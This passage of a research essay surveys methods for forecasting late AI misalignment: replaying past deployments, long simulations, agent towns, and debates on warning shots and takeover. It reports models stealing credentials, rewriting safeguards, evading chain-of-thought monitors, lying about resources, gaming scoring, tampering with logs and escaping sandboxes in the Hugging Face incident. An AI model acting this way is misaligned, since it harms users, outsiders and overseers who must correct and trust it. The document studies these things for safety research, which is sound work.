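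OpenAI uses a second AI to simulate the tools. When the agent tries to open a file or contact a server, the simulator writes a plausible response. It can look up the original run, so that a repeated command gets the same result as before, and it can run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It also has a database of past commands and their results, and can read from network services without changing anything. The simulator has to reproduce past tool failures too, because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.

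The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI's own staff, using GPT-5.5 to replay work that GPT-5.4 had done. They then gave GPT-5.4 pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and had it judge which was real. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own work, it also misbehaved about as often as it had in the real runs.

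The simulator and the judge had gone through eight rounds of improvement against each other, so the 49.5% result shows that this judge could no longer tell the difference, but a stronger model still might. The simulator also has the fewest examples to draw on when the new model does something the old one never tried. If an agent began quietly copying itself to an outside server, there would be no earlier response to imitate, and a strange reply might reveal the simulation just as the dangerous behaviour started.

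### The replay of GPT-6 Astra

The newest published use of the method is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each replayed the same 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI. An AI monitor graded their behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra at level 3 34 times and Sol 73 times.

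In one of these cases, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages as though it were that service. In another, a safeguard allowed changes to go live only from the main version of the code, and Astra rewrote the safeguard to permit an exception. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys, but less often for most other kinds of behaviour.

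Level 4 covers actions in a larger misaligned plan, the category closest to a treacherous turn. The monitor flagged neither model at that level. With 54,218 tasks, the usual statistical bound would put the rate of such actions below about one in 18,000 tasks, but only if the monitor would recognise the plan.

The monitor may miss misbehaviour because it relies on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitors while sabotaging a task, it sometimes succeeded. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

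Astra also wrote more often that it might be in a test, doing so in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. A judge took Astra's simulated runs for the real ones 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was again close to reality, but the judge was Sol. OpenAI points out that Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test. This doesn't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down, and Astra is better than Sol at leaving things out.

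A targeted test of the same model was much less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in very hard simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often remarked that the setting might be simulated, so nobody knows whether it would have done the same on the real internet.

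The two results are compatible because ordinary engineering tasks rarely give an agent a reason to attack outsiders, so a random sample of them includes few situations where it might. A low rate of attacks in replay is good evidence of how the model will behave in next month's ordinary work, but weak evidence for the one unusual task that may account for most of the danger.

### Could outsiders check the results?

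As of early October 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the main study, and none could fully do so without ChatGPT's private logs. Outsiders can instead replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, a collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Forecasts from 100,000 of these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

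Old chats are least useful for forecasting how a model will behave as an agent. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents' work as in the rest. About two thirds of the chats contained at most two user messages, and some consisted of a single "hello".

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the chats with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. For the 11 models they could compare, the ranking almost perfectly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented conversations. This might mean that everyday chats show how a model would act when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll think it might equally mean that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults, such as giving in too easily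 or making things up, in which case the match would be weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. They don't know which explanation is right.

### What replay can tell us about a late catastrophe

An electricity company that replaces its grid AI every year could test the next model before installing it by replaying last year's alarms and operators' messages and seeing how the model responds. If the new model ignored one manual override in a thousand, the company would probably find out before any customer lost power. The company could also publish its forecast and be held accountable for its accuracy, which most developers don't currently offer.

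The same replay would be poor at finding drift. Each replayed conversation stops after one new reply, and everything before that reply comes from the old model. If the new model would gradually come to distrust its operators through a hundred exchanges of its own, the test would cover only the first. The OpenAI researchers tried simulating several exchanges and saw no meaningful improvement, but they were forecasting common faults in chats, few of which need a long history to develop.

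Past use is also weak evidence about abilities that an AI has never had. People give a more capable model harder work and connect it to more systems, and last year's logs don't include that work or those connections. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* cautions against treating its results as evidence about sudden changes in capability. Those changes matter most in a sharp left turn. If the grid AI had just learned to trade on energy markets, replaying five years of voltage control would test only the abilities it had before.

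Replaying past conversations can miss rare failures even if conditions stay the same. In these experiments, OpenAI did not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and it recommends the method as a supplement to tests that deliberately look for extreme cases. The researchers hope to measure rarer failures by replaying more of the riskier conversations and correcting the estimate for the skewed sample, but this works only if testers can tell which conversations are risky. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Replaying unaltered conversations from 2026 would never set it off, and Hilton considers examining such a model's internal workings more promising than sampling more of its answers.

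Comparing the forecast with real use after release can expose some deception. If a model recognised the replay and behaved better in it, the model would misbehave more often in use than predicted, and the company would notice. The comparison would not expose an AI that waited five years for its chance, because its behaviour would match the forecast until then. To tempt such an AI, testers would have to add a convincing opportunity to the old conversations and let the AI act on it for longer than a single reply.

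## Running AI agents in simulated worlds for days or longer

Unlike a replayed conversation, a simulated world can give an AI a long history of its own. The AI makes a decision, deals with the consequences and remembers them when it makes the next one. Before installing a new AI to manage its grid, an electricity company could connect it to a simulated network with invented customers, storms and operators, and watch it run that network for five simulated years.

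In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell wants to go further and raise AIs in simulation sandboxes, or "simboxes", that give them no hint of anything outside.

### Growing up without computers

Cannell's agents would be born, grow up and die in low-tech worlds where nobody has a word for computation or simulation. Magic would replace technology, so that designers could include a counterpart to nuclear weapons and fit centuries of invention into a short history. Human judges would watch the agents, read their thoughts and score how much they help others. The agents would never know that anyone was judging them, so they could not learn to please the judges.

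The history ends when one agent acquires decisive power. That agent can then sacrifice itself to revive all the others and empower them permanently, or it can rule the world forever and leave them worse off. This choice represents the moment when a real AI could overpower humanity. Cannell would also copy the other agents out of the simulation, show them the worlds that different winners had made, and ask which one they would rather live in.

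Developers would run many such histories. Cannell expects agents to begin selfishly and become altruistic as they mature, so a short trial could also mislead by giving a bad score to an agent that would later become altruistic.

Cannell worries less about agents escaping than about their religions. An agent that expects a god to judge it has a reason to be kind whether or not it cares about anyone, so the judges could learn little from its kindness. World designers would have to leave such beliefs out or make the afterlife depend on something irrelevant to kindness. He mentions an Aztec paradise for people who drowned, were struck by lightning or died of particular diseases.

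The main weakness of the plan is that developers would release a different AI from the one that passes the trial. The trial mostly tests a design, and developers would then train a new AI of that design on human knowledge. Cannell expects a good design to produce an AI that recognises other minds and helps them in whatever world it grows up in. That is a large assumption, because the released AI would have a different upbringing and would know about computers, tests and its own makers.

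Cannell doubted that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, would lead to human-level AI in their existing form. Developers have since made them much more capable by training them on vast amounts of human text, which includes a great deal about simulations. To follow Cannell's plan, a company would have to train another model without that text, and that model would probably be much less capable than the one the company wanted to test.

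### What the simulated years would have to contain

Even a company that gave up on secrecy would have to decide what to put into the simulated world, and each of the four explanations for the January blackout would require different contents.

To reveal drift, the trial has to give the AI as much experience as it will gather in use. Simulated time is a poor measure of that experience. In the experiments on drift, 16 simulated years of stock trading involved less than a hundredth as much text as the simulated vending-machine business.

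Simulated years can pass quickly if the AI thinks faster than its work requires. If the grid AI makes one decision a minute and needs two seconds for each, it could get through five simulated years in two months. Cannell did not expect large speed-ups for a single AI of human-brain size. He suggested that a hundred copies could live in a hundred worlds and pool what they learn, which would give each copy about a hundred times the usual experience. But pooled learning can itself change behaviour, so the test result would apply to the released AI only if it learned in the same way.

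To expose a treacherous turn, the simulated world has to offer an opportunity that the AI believes is real. Testers could start the simulation on the day the company's last engineer leaves instead of waiting five years for that day, provided the AI accepts the history they invented. They would also have to offer something the AI wants, because an AI that cares about the real power grid gains nothing by seizing a simulated one.

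A sharp left turn is harder to simulate, because testers cannot give the AI the abilities of a model that nobody has trained yet. They could let the AI keep learning in the simulated world until its abilities exceeded those it gained in training, but they would then have a dangerous AI running in a test system.

Simulation is best suited to testing for rare triggers, because designers can cause an unusual event, such as a record frost, whenever they like. But an AI might turn dangerous only when three such events are combined, and the test would have to include the right three. There are 1,140 ways to choose three kinds of event from a list of 20, and 19,600 from a list of 50. The list also contains only events that someone has thought of.

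### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, a much simpler experiment, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) used existing language models to run ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Earlier simulated societies were shorter. Smallville, a 2023 Stanford project, covered at most seven simulated days, and Project Sid, set in Minecraft, lasted four hours.

The town had more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall where a proposal with 70% support could change the rules. Each agent had a job, a diary, lasting memories and more than 120 tools. Agents could read real news, and the town's weather matched New York's. An agent's energy ran down constantly, and the agent died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned every few days by persuading the others that they had achieved something worthwhile.

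The live news made the town more realistic, but it also tied the agents to the real calendar. A trial that covers five simulated years therefore takes five real years, unless the testers replace the live feeds with invented news.

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town with the same jobs, rules and starting conditions. In each of the first four, a single model controlled all ten agents. In the fifth, Claude and GPT-5-mini controlled two agents each, and Grok and Gemini controlled three each. The table shows the results. Its crime figures cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account of the study.

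| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

Claude's agents passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inaction, and went on to vote in favour 98% of the time. Emergence AI thinks they were mostly approving each other's ideas without much scrutiny. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. The GPT-5-mini agents harmed almost no one but neglected to keep themselves alive. Their town would have scored almost as well as Claude's on a safety test that counted only crimes.

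The deceptions in the last column are ones that Akkil and colleagues could check against the town's records. In the most common kind, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would soon shut down, when it still had some. Claude's town, the one with no crimes, had the most proven deceptions.

### How far to trust the numbers

The agents' instructions encouraged some of the misconduct. They listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, then added that physical violence was criminal. One agent's job was to create conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary, and another was told to take what it could. A crime in this town may therefore show how a model handles contradictory instructions, and is weaker evidence of whether it has abandoned its developers' aims. The comparison between models is still fair because they all received the same instructions.

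Some of the counts disagree. The company gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. That breakdown lists 28 acts of arson by an agent called Flora, while an appendix lists 56. The gaps between the towns are too large for such errors to explain, but small differences in the counts are unreliable.

All six researchers work for Emergence AI, a startup that builds AI agents for businesses, so they have a commercial interest in showing that long-running agents need new kinds of testing and control. They ran each town several times and report the same broad outcome each time. They publish figures for only one run of each town, which they consider representative, and do not say how much the other runs varied.

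They also used cheaper models instead of each company's best, and they say that the study does not rank models. The press ranked them anyway, as in the headline of Angelo's (2026) report for Fortune, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*.

### The same models in mixed company

Some models behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. Akkil and colleagues compared the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in single-model towns and in a mixed town. Grok's share fell from 4.6% to 0.4% in the mixed town, and Gemini's fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. GPT-5-mini's rose slightly, from 0.4% to 0.5%, and Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%.

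Claude's increase comes from a single quarrel. Claude controlled an agent called Kade in both towns. In the Claude town, Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, Flora, a Gemini agent, burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent had none. One agent retaliating in one quarrel is weak evidence for Emergence AI's interpretation that safe agents learn unsafe norms from their peers.

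Grok's rate fell much more, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained it. The characters' jobs may also explain part of the fall. In the Grok town, Grok played all ten characters, including the mediator, who had to provoke conflict, and the strategist, who controlled the flow of credits. Both were fighting on the first day. In the mixed town, Gemini played these two characters and Grok played three others. A fairer comparison would look at only those three characters in both towns.

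The agents' jobs don't fully explain the violations, because the Gemini agent instructed to provoke conflict committed only three, while two other Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237. Akkil and colleagues conclude that certifying a model in isolation is not enough, and that testers should also try it among the kinds of agents it will meet in use. This advice is sensible, though the evidence for it is weak. The electricity company, for example, would want to know how its AI behaves when a rival's trading AI keeps cheating it.

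### What the first week showed

The towns had already diverged by the end of the first week. Akkil and colleagues therefore hope that operators could use a system's first days to predict where it will end up. But Emergence AI warns in its own account that societies of agents can reach a tipping point and collapse at once, so people monitoring them may step in too late.

The mixed town's crime count rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain one another. A simpler explanation, from the company's account, is that seven of the ten agents had died.

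One kind of misbehaviour, deception, did appear late. An AI classifier searched every action in the Claude town and found 29 cases, all of which the researchers confirmed. Eighteen were lies about credits, and the other 11 were part of experiments in which agents spread false claims to see who would believe them. According to the daily totals, none of the 29 occurred in the first nine days, so a one-week trial would have found no deception in this town.

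The daily totals do not show why the deception began then. The agents may have changed as their memories grew, or something in the town may have given them a reason to lie for the first time. The 29 cases came from only about six episodes, and the classifier may have missed subtler lies from the first week. Even so, this is a small, real example of agents that behaved well until the test had run for a while.

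The agents' behavior does not resemble a treacherous turn, and the trial was badly suited to finding one. The agents could gain little by waiting, since nothing in their town was as valuable as control of a country's power supply. They also could not steal in secret, because the theft tool identified the thief to the victim and everyone nearby. An AI with a hidden plan would also have behaved as reassuringly in the first week as an honest one.

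The study did not test how agents respond to shocks either. The software can stage phishing attacks, sudden shortages and infrastructure failures, or make one agent turn on the rest, but in this study the towns differed only in their models. Running the Claude town again with a severe shortage in the second week would show whether its peace depended on having enough resources.

### Keeping an AI unsure that its world is real

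Each agent was openly told, at the start of its instructions, that it was an AI agent in Emergence World and which model powered it. Emergence AI reports that some agents recognised that other worlds existed and tried to interact with them. One tested whether its posts on the town's noticeboard could manipulate the humans running the simulation.

Some people at AI companies hope to deceive a more capable AI about whether it is in a simulation. According to Yudkowsky and Soares in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their book, the plan is to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one and repeat this several times. When it reaches the real world, it may suspect another simulation and might then leave humanity alone even when it could win, for fear that its true makers were watching.

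Yudkowsky and Soares think a capable AI would realize it was in a simulation. The real world contains people, computer chips and a history that leads to both, which explains where the AI came from. It also contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run, whereas a simulation is usually much smaller than the AI inside it. The AI could also test its world by making a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, to which human traders might respond with a billion trades over the next day. Its makers could easily fake a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that looked like intelligent people reacting to that one.

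This argument is strongest for an AI that far exceeds human intelligence and can look around freely. A grid AI that sees only voltages and operators' messages could not run the stock-market test. But a company that isolated it this much would also deny it most of the opportunities people fear it would take.

The AI might remain unsure whether it is in a test, and that doubt could be enough to restrain it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a takeover is worth 1 to the AI if the world is real and 0 if it is a test, while cooperation is worth c in both cases. If the AI thinks the chance of a test is q, the expected value of a takeover is 1 − q, so it cooperates as long as c is greater than 1 − q. An AI that already has most of what it wants, with c at 0.9, cooperates if it thinks the chance of a test is above 10%, but an AI with enormous ambitions, with c at 0.001, has to be more than 99.9%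 sure that it is in a test.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly described how an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals might behave in ways it expects its simulators to reward (recounted in Habdank, 2026, *A testable framework for AI alignment*). Doubt about whether they are in a simulation would therefore be most effective at restraining the AIs that have least to gain from a takeover.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI unsure whether it is in a simulation has no special reason to think the unknown simulators want it to be kind to humans. The simulators might as easily be upset if it spared humans. The AI would weigh these remote possibilities against the resources that humans control, which would certainly be useful to it. In the calculation, q would then have to mean the chance of being in a test whose makers punish harm to humans, which could be far smaller than the chance of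 being in a test at all.

To supply the missing direction, Habdank proposes giving an AI a worldview called Simulation Theology, in which the universe is a simulation that a higher being runs to train human minds. If humanity died out, the simulation would lose its purpose, and the being would switch it off along with the AI. The being sees everything, so the AI could not hide a betrayal. Habdank offers this as a hypothesis for experiments, not as a fact, and wants developers to be open about it.

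Habdank relies on evidence that some models behave better when they think they are being tested. But he admits that a badly misaligned AI may be the least likely to accept his worldview, or may only pretend to accept it.

The belief could also have the opposite effect. Habdank cites an argument by Hanson that people who might be living in a simulation should live more for today and care less about others. An AI that mistakes the real world for a test may think nobody will get hurt. If the grid AI believed its customers weren't real, it would have one less reason to keep their homes heated.

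Restraining an AI and learning what it wants also require it to hold opposite beliefs. Cannell doesn't want the agents in his simulated worlds to expect judgment, because that expectation hides their true motives, while Habdank wants to instil it because it would make an AI behave. An AI that can never tell whether it is in a test may behave well everywhere, which would be a benefit. But a trial could not then reveal whether the AI cared about people, and the company would have to rely on the AI staying unsure.

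### Offering an AI a chance to seize power

Testers cannot safely give an AI a real chance to take over, and a capable AI may recognise a simulated one. It is less likely to recognise a more convincing simulation, but the easiest way to make a simulated world convincing is to connect it to the real one, which can make the test dangerous.

Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022), which discusses Cannell's plan, raises the concern that a simbox has to be realistic enough for people to judge whether the AI is aligned, but must not let the AI break out. Cannell keeps his agents ignorant for this reason. He warns that a moderately superhuman AI that had read much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation might be hard to contain, and advises against trying. Companies now want to test AIs that fit this description, except that they are not superhuman in every field.

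Models have already escaped from tests, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. According to Habdank, one of OpenAI's own teams had noticed the agents using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the people who handle security incidents did not understand its significance until July. In another case, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network filter. The monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the run continued for two and a half hours.

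A trial that lasts months gives agents more time to find such gaps, and it may also make the people monitoring them less attentive. Testers who plan to offer a false chance of taking over would need to be able to stop the simulation within seconds. They would also have to assume that an AI that tries to take over might try to escape the simulation once it discovers the chance was false.

Akkil and colleagues recommend making harmful actions impossible instead of relying on the AI not to choose them. A separate program would check every command before it took effect and block any that didn't meet fixed conditions, whatever the AI said. If the electricity company used the same checks in the simulated network and the real one, the AI would have no more opportunity to do harm in real use than in the trial. But the grid AI has to be able to disconnect a district within seconds to save the rest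 of the network. A program that allows this in an emergency would need a way to verify that the emergency was real, and much of its information might come from the AI.

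## Whether small failures would come before a catastrophe

A company could manage with imperfect tests if its AIs failed in small ways before they failed in a large one. Suppose the grid AI had cut power to a single village two years before the January blackout. The engineers would have restored it, looked for the cause and perhaps found what was wrong with the whole system. People who write about AI risk call such an event a warning shot, meaning a failure bad enough to alarm people but small enough to survive and learn from.

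### A decade to notice

Hanson thinks people would have plenty of warning, and he begins his argument with economic history. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output in each period grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that another such period might begin within a century.

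In a 2023 post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes at length, Hanson names AI as the most likely cause of the next transition to faster economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and it might then double every few months. He thinks the transition would take roughly a decade, long enough for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems. He adds that in earlier transitions large parts of the world advanced together, and no tiny part suddenly wiped out all the rest.

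He accepts that a sudden catastrophe is possible, but only if several unlikely things happen together. A small company would have to find one extremely powerful innovation and keep it from everyone else while its AI outgrew the rest of the world combined. The AI would need plans of its own, far greater intelligence than people at almost everything, and the ability to coordinate operations on a scale that large organisations find very hard to manage. Finally, after passing thorough tests, it would have to become badly misaligned too quickly or secretly for its monitors to notice.

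Five independent conditions with even odds would all hold only 3% of the time. These conditions are not independent, because an AI far smarter than people would probably also be good at coordinating itself and keeping secrets. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the point about coordination. It also raises the question of when it is valid to use a historical trend to predict something new. To work out whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, people would calculate the effects of the blast rather than consult the history of economic growth.

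Hanson also thinks a second, even faster transition might follow within a year or two of the first. Testers who had a decade to get used to the first would have far less time for the second.

His other argument is that technology rarely advances in large jumps. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he mentions the record for the best locomotive, which has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. Similarly, the most famous scientific papers account for only a small share of all citations. He therefore expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks much less plausible in 2026. But his claim about jumps doesn't depend on that timeline, and the steady rise of Epoch AI's index since 2024 fits it.

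In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one person objects that superintelligence cannot explain why an AI's owners missed its early growth, because the AI was not yet superintelligent then. Another replies that the AI would not have to outwit its owners, because companies have no good measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic way to halt a training run that produces them. Companies have since begun to measure such abilities. Another comment suggests that a firm would soon notice if unhappy customers left. That would expose an AI that did its job badly, but an AI waiting to turn on its owners has no reason to cost them money before it is ready to act.

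### Slow adoption and outside defences

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect even slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI can improve quickly in the laboratory but still take decades to change how people work. Electricity brought few gains in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed.

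Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption works as a series of tests, because an organisation will not let an AI make important decisions until the AI has proved reliable at less important ones. They imagine a robot that someone sends to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

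This argument works well for an AI that misunderstands people, but not for one that behaves well in minor jobs to get a major one. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They expect better AI to help detect deception as well as commit it, and they point out that defenders can examine an AI's internal workings.

They don't rely on catching every failure early, either. Most of their defences lie outside the AI: access to only the systems it needs, equipment that returns to a safe state when something breaks, and circuit breakers that stop operations at a set limit. Regulators introduced such circuit breakers after the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading probably played a part. An electricity company that followed this advice would also have kept enough engineers to run the grid by hand, so the January blackout might have lasted hours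 instead of three weeks.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples are less reassuring. Epic, a hospital software company, tested a tool for predicting sepsis and found it highly accurate, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis.

People also learn more slowly from failures when they cannot tell what caused them. After the self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence, it fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Social media companies have faced much less pressure, because researchers disagree about how much harm their products do. If the grid AI slightly increased the number of small power cuts each winter, people could easily blame the weather.

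### Before and after an AI could win

Yudkowsky and Soares think small failures cannot settle whether an AI's alignment will last once AIs can kill everyone, or resist correction, if they want to. *A Closer Look at Before and After* divides AI development at that point. Developers can learn from failed tests only before it, but alignment has to hold after it.

In their view, more sophisticated tests do not remove this problem. Researchers might learn to read an AI's thoughts and predict what it would think if it could really take over, but the prediction would still rest on an untested theory of how AI minds change. A plan to have several superintelligent AIs police one another has the same problem. People could rehearse it with weaker AIs, but its first real trial would come after the dividing point.

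They extend their comparison with Newton's mechanics into a story about aliens who promise humanity great wealth if it makes an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if it fails. A regulator would have to refuse the bargain because Mercury's orbit differs slightly from Newton's predictions, while scientists protested that all the other evidence supported them.

Soares writes in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that "at least some aspects" of an AI's design will have to rely on a theory that works on the first high-stakes attempt. Developers could still learn about other aspects by trial and error. Soares and Yudkowsky grant that engineers who understand their work well sometimes succeed on the first attempt, as some builders of space probes have.

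*Will there be warning shots?* argues that earlier disasters would probably help little. An AI that could defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any warning shot would come from a weaker AI. People could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping with a biological weapon, companies might say that the AI had been too stupid to see through the trick and that the answer was to make AIs smarter.

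A warning is also more useful to people who understand what went wrong. After a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1, NASA traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause.

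### What makes a first try critical

Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, thinks the phrase "first critical try" conflates several ideas. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because a drinker killed by poison could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about it, because poison is so unlikely. Having only one chance is therefore alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. Humans also landed on the moon on the first attempt, after a lot of practice in conditions where mistakes did less harm. Carlsmith's central question is whether developers can practise alignment in the same way. They can certainly learn from failures short of extinction, including takeover attempts that they catch.

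In his account, a try becomes critical when AIs would succeed if they tried to take over. He distinguishes four ways this could happen.

| Kind of advantage | What the AIs would have to do | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over alone | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs agree to try together | Depend less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
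| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power at about the same time, without an agreement | Hardest to prevent, because stopping communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a longer period, without an agreement | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Preventing a takeover by one AI may make a coordinated takeover by several possible. If only a superhuman AI can defend a power grid against a superhuman hacker, people need at least two such AIs, and the two might cooperate. AIs could also act at the same time without talking to one another. A war might give many of them a good opportunity at once, or one AI's attempt might prompt others to join in before they lose their chance.

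How much warning people get differs from row to row. In the last row, the early failures are part of the takeover, so they serve as warning shots. If an AI escapes in one country and another escapes elsewhere six months later, people have half a year to deal with the first. If the escapes are only a few days apart, people may not have worked out what happened before the second. An AI that can take over alone need not give any sign beforehand. Carlsmith adds that people might not know when the first critical try was taking place, and that more critical tries could follow.

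### Why Barak expects to see warning signs

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes the misalignment of current models as "bounded" in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a personal essay from July 2026. He writes that a model may cheat at its task or break obvious rules to finish it, but that the failure is still related to the task, and the model is not secretly working towards an unrelated goal of its own.

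If that remains true, developers can use AIs to monitor AIs. If five monitors each miss 40% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only about 1%. But if the monitors share a hidden goal with the AI they are watching, they could let every harmful action through, and adding more monitors would not help.

Barak cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long, so it could carry out a long plan, and he sees no sign that models like it are scheming. He acknowledges the objection that they may be scheming too well for anyone to notice. He proposes monitoring models throughout training, in the hope of catching the first attempts before they become skilful. Monitoring would fail if a model never went through an obviously clumsy stage.

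He also expects misalignment to grow or shrink as AIs help build their successors, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed the same. Over ten generations, shrinking by a fifth each time would leave about 11% of it, while growing by a fifth each time would make it about six times as large. Developers who measured each generation might spot this trend long before a catastrophe, but only for the kinds of misalignment they can detect.

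Barak thinks that if AI turns out badly, the cause will probably be many problems acting together rather than one dramatic failure. He is optimistic, but not certain, that developers can reduce misalignment.

### Speed and a single leader

A slow transition would give people more time to act on a warning. But an AI with no real chance to take over would still differ from one that has such a chance, so Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on a sudden leap. Hanson would reply that over ten years people could watch AIs gain a little power at a time and correct them at each step. This reply is good only if AIs reveal their aims as they gain power, rather than waiting until they can take over.

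Hanson also takes comfort from the number of competitors. He compares AI ventures to large organisations, which are already far more capable than any one person, and says competition keeps those organisations tolerable. He thinks an AI might take over the company that owns it, in something like a coup, but that humanity would be fine if each company were only a small part of the world. The lead on Epoch AI's index changes often, which supports his view that nobody will pull far ahead. But many companies do not guarantee many independent AIs, since a single company may run thousands of copies of the same model.

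### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards but had controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then parts of Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

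OpenAI let the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found. Within four hours the agents had worked out a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that nobody had authorised, and METR reported that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent concluded that another was uploading malicious files and refused to take part.

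OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the attack. That may be true, but it is OpenAI's own judgment about a hypothetical case, and those safeguards did not prevent the actual attack.

### Did this failure resemble a catastrophic one?

The agents' goals fit Barak's description. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and a Hugging Face engineer as saying that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". They went much too far in pursuit of a good score. Nothing in these accounts suggests a plan that extended beyond the test.

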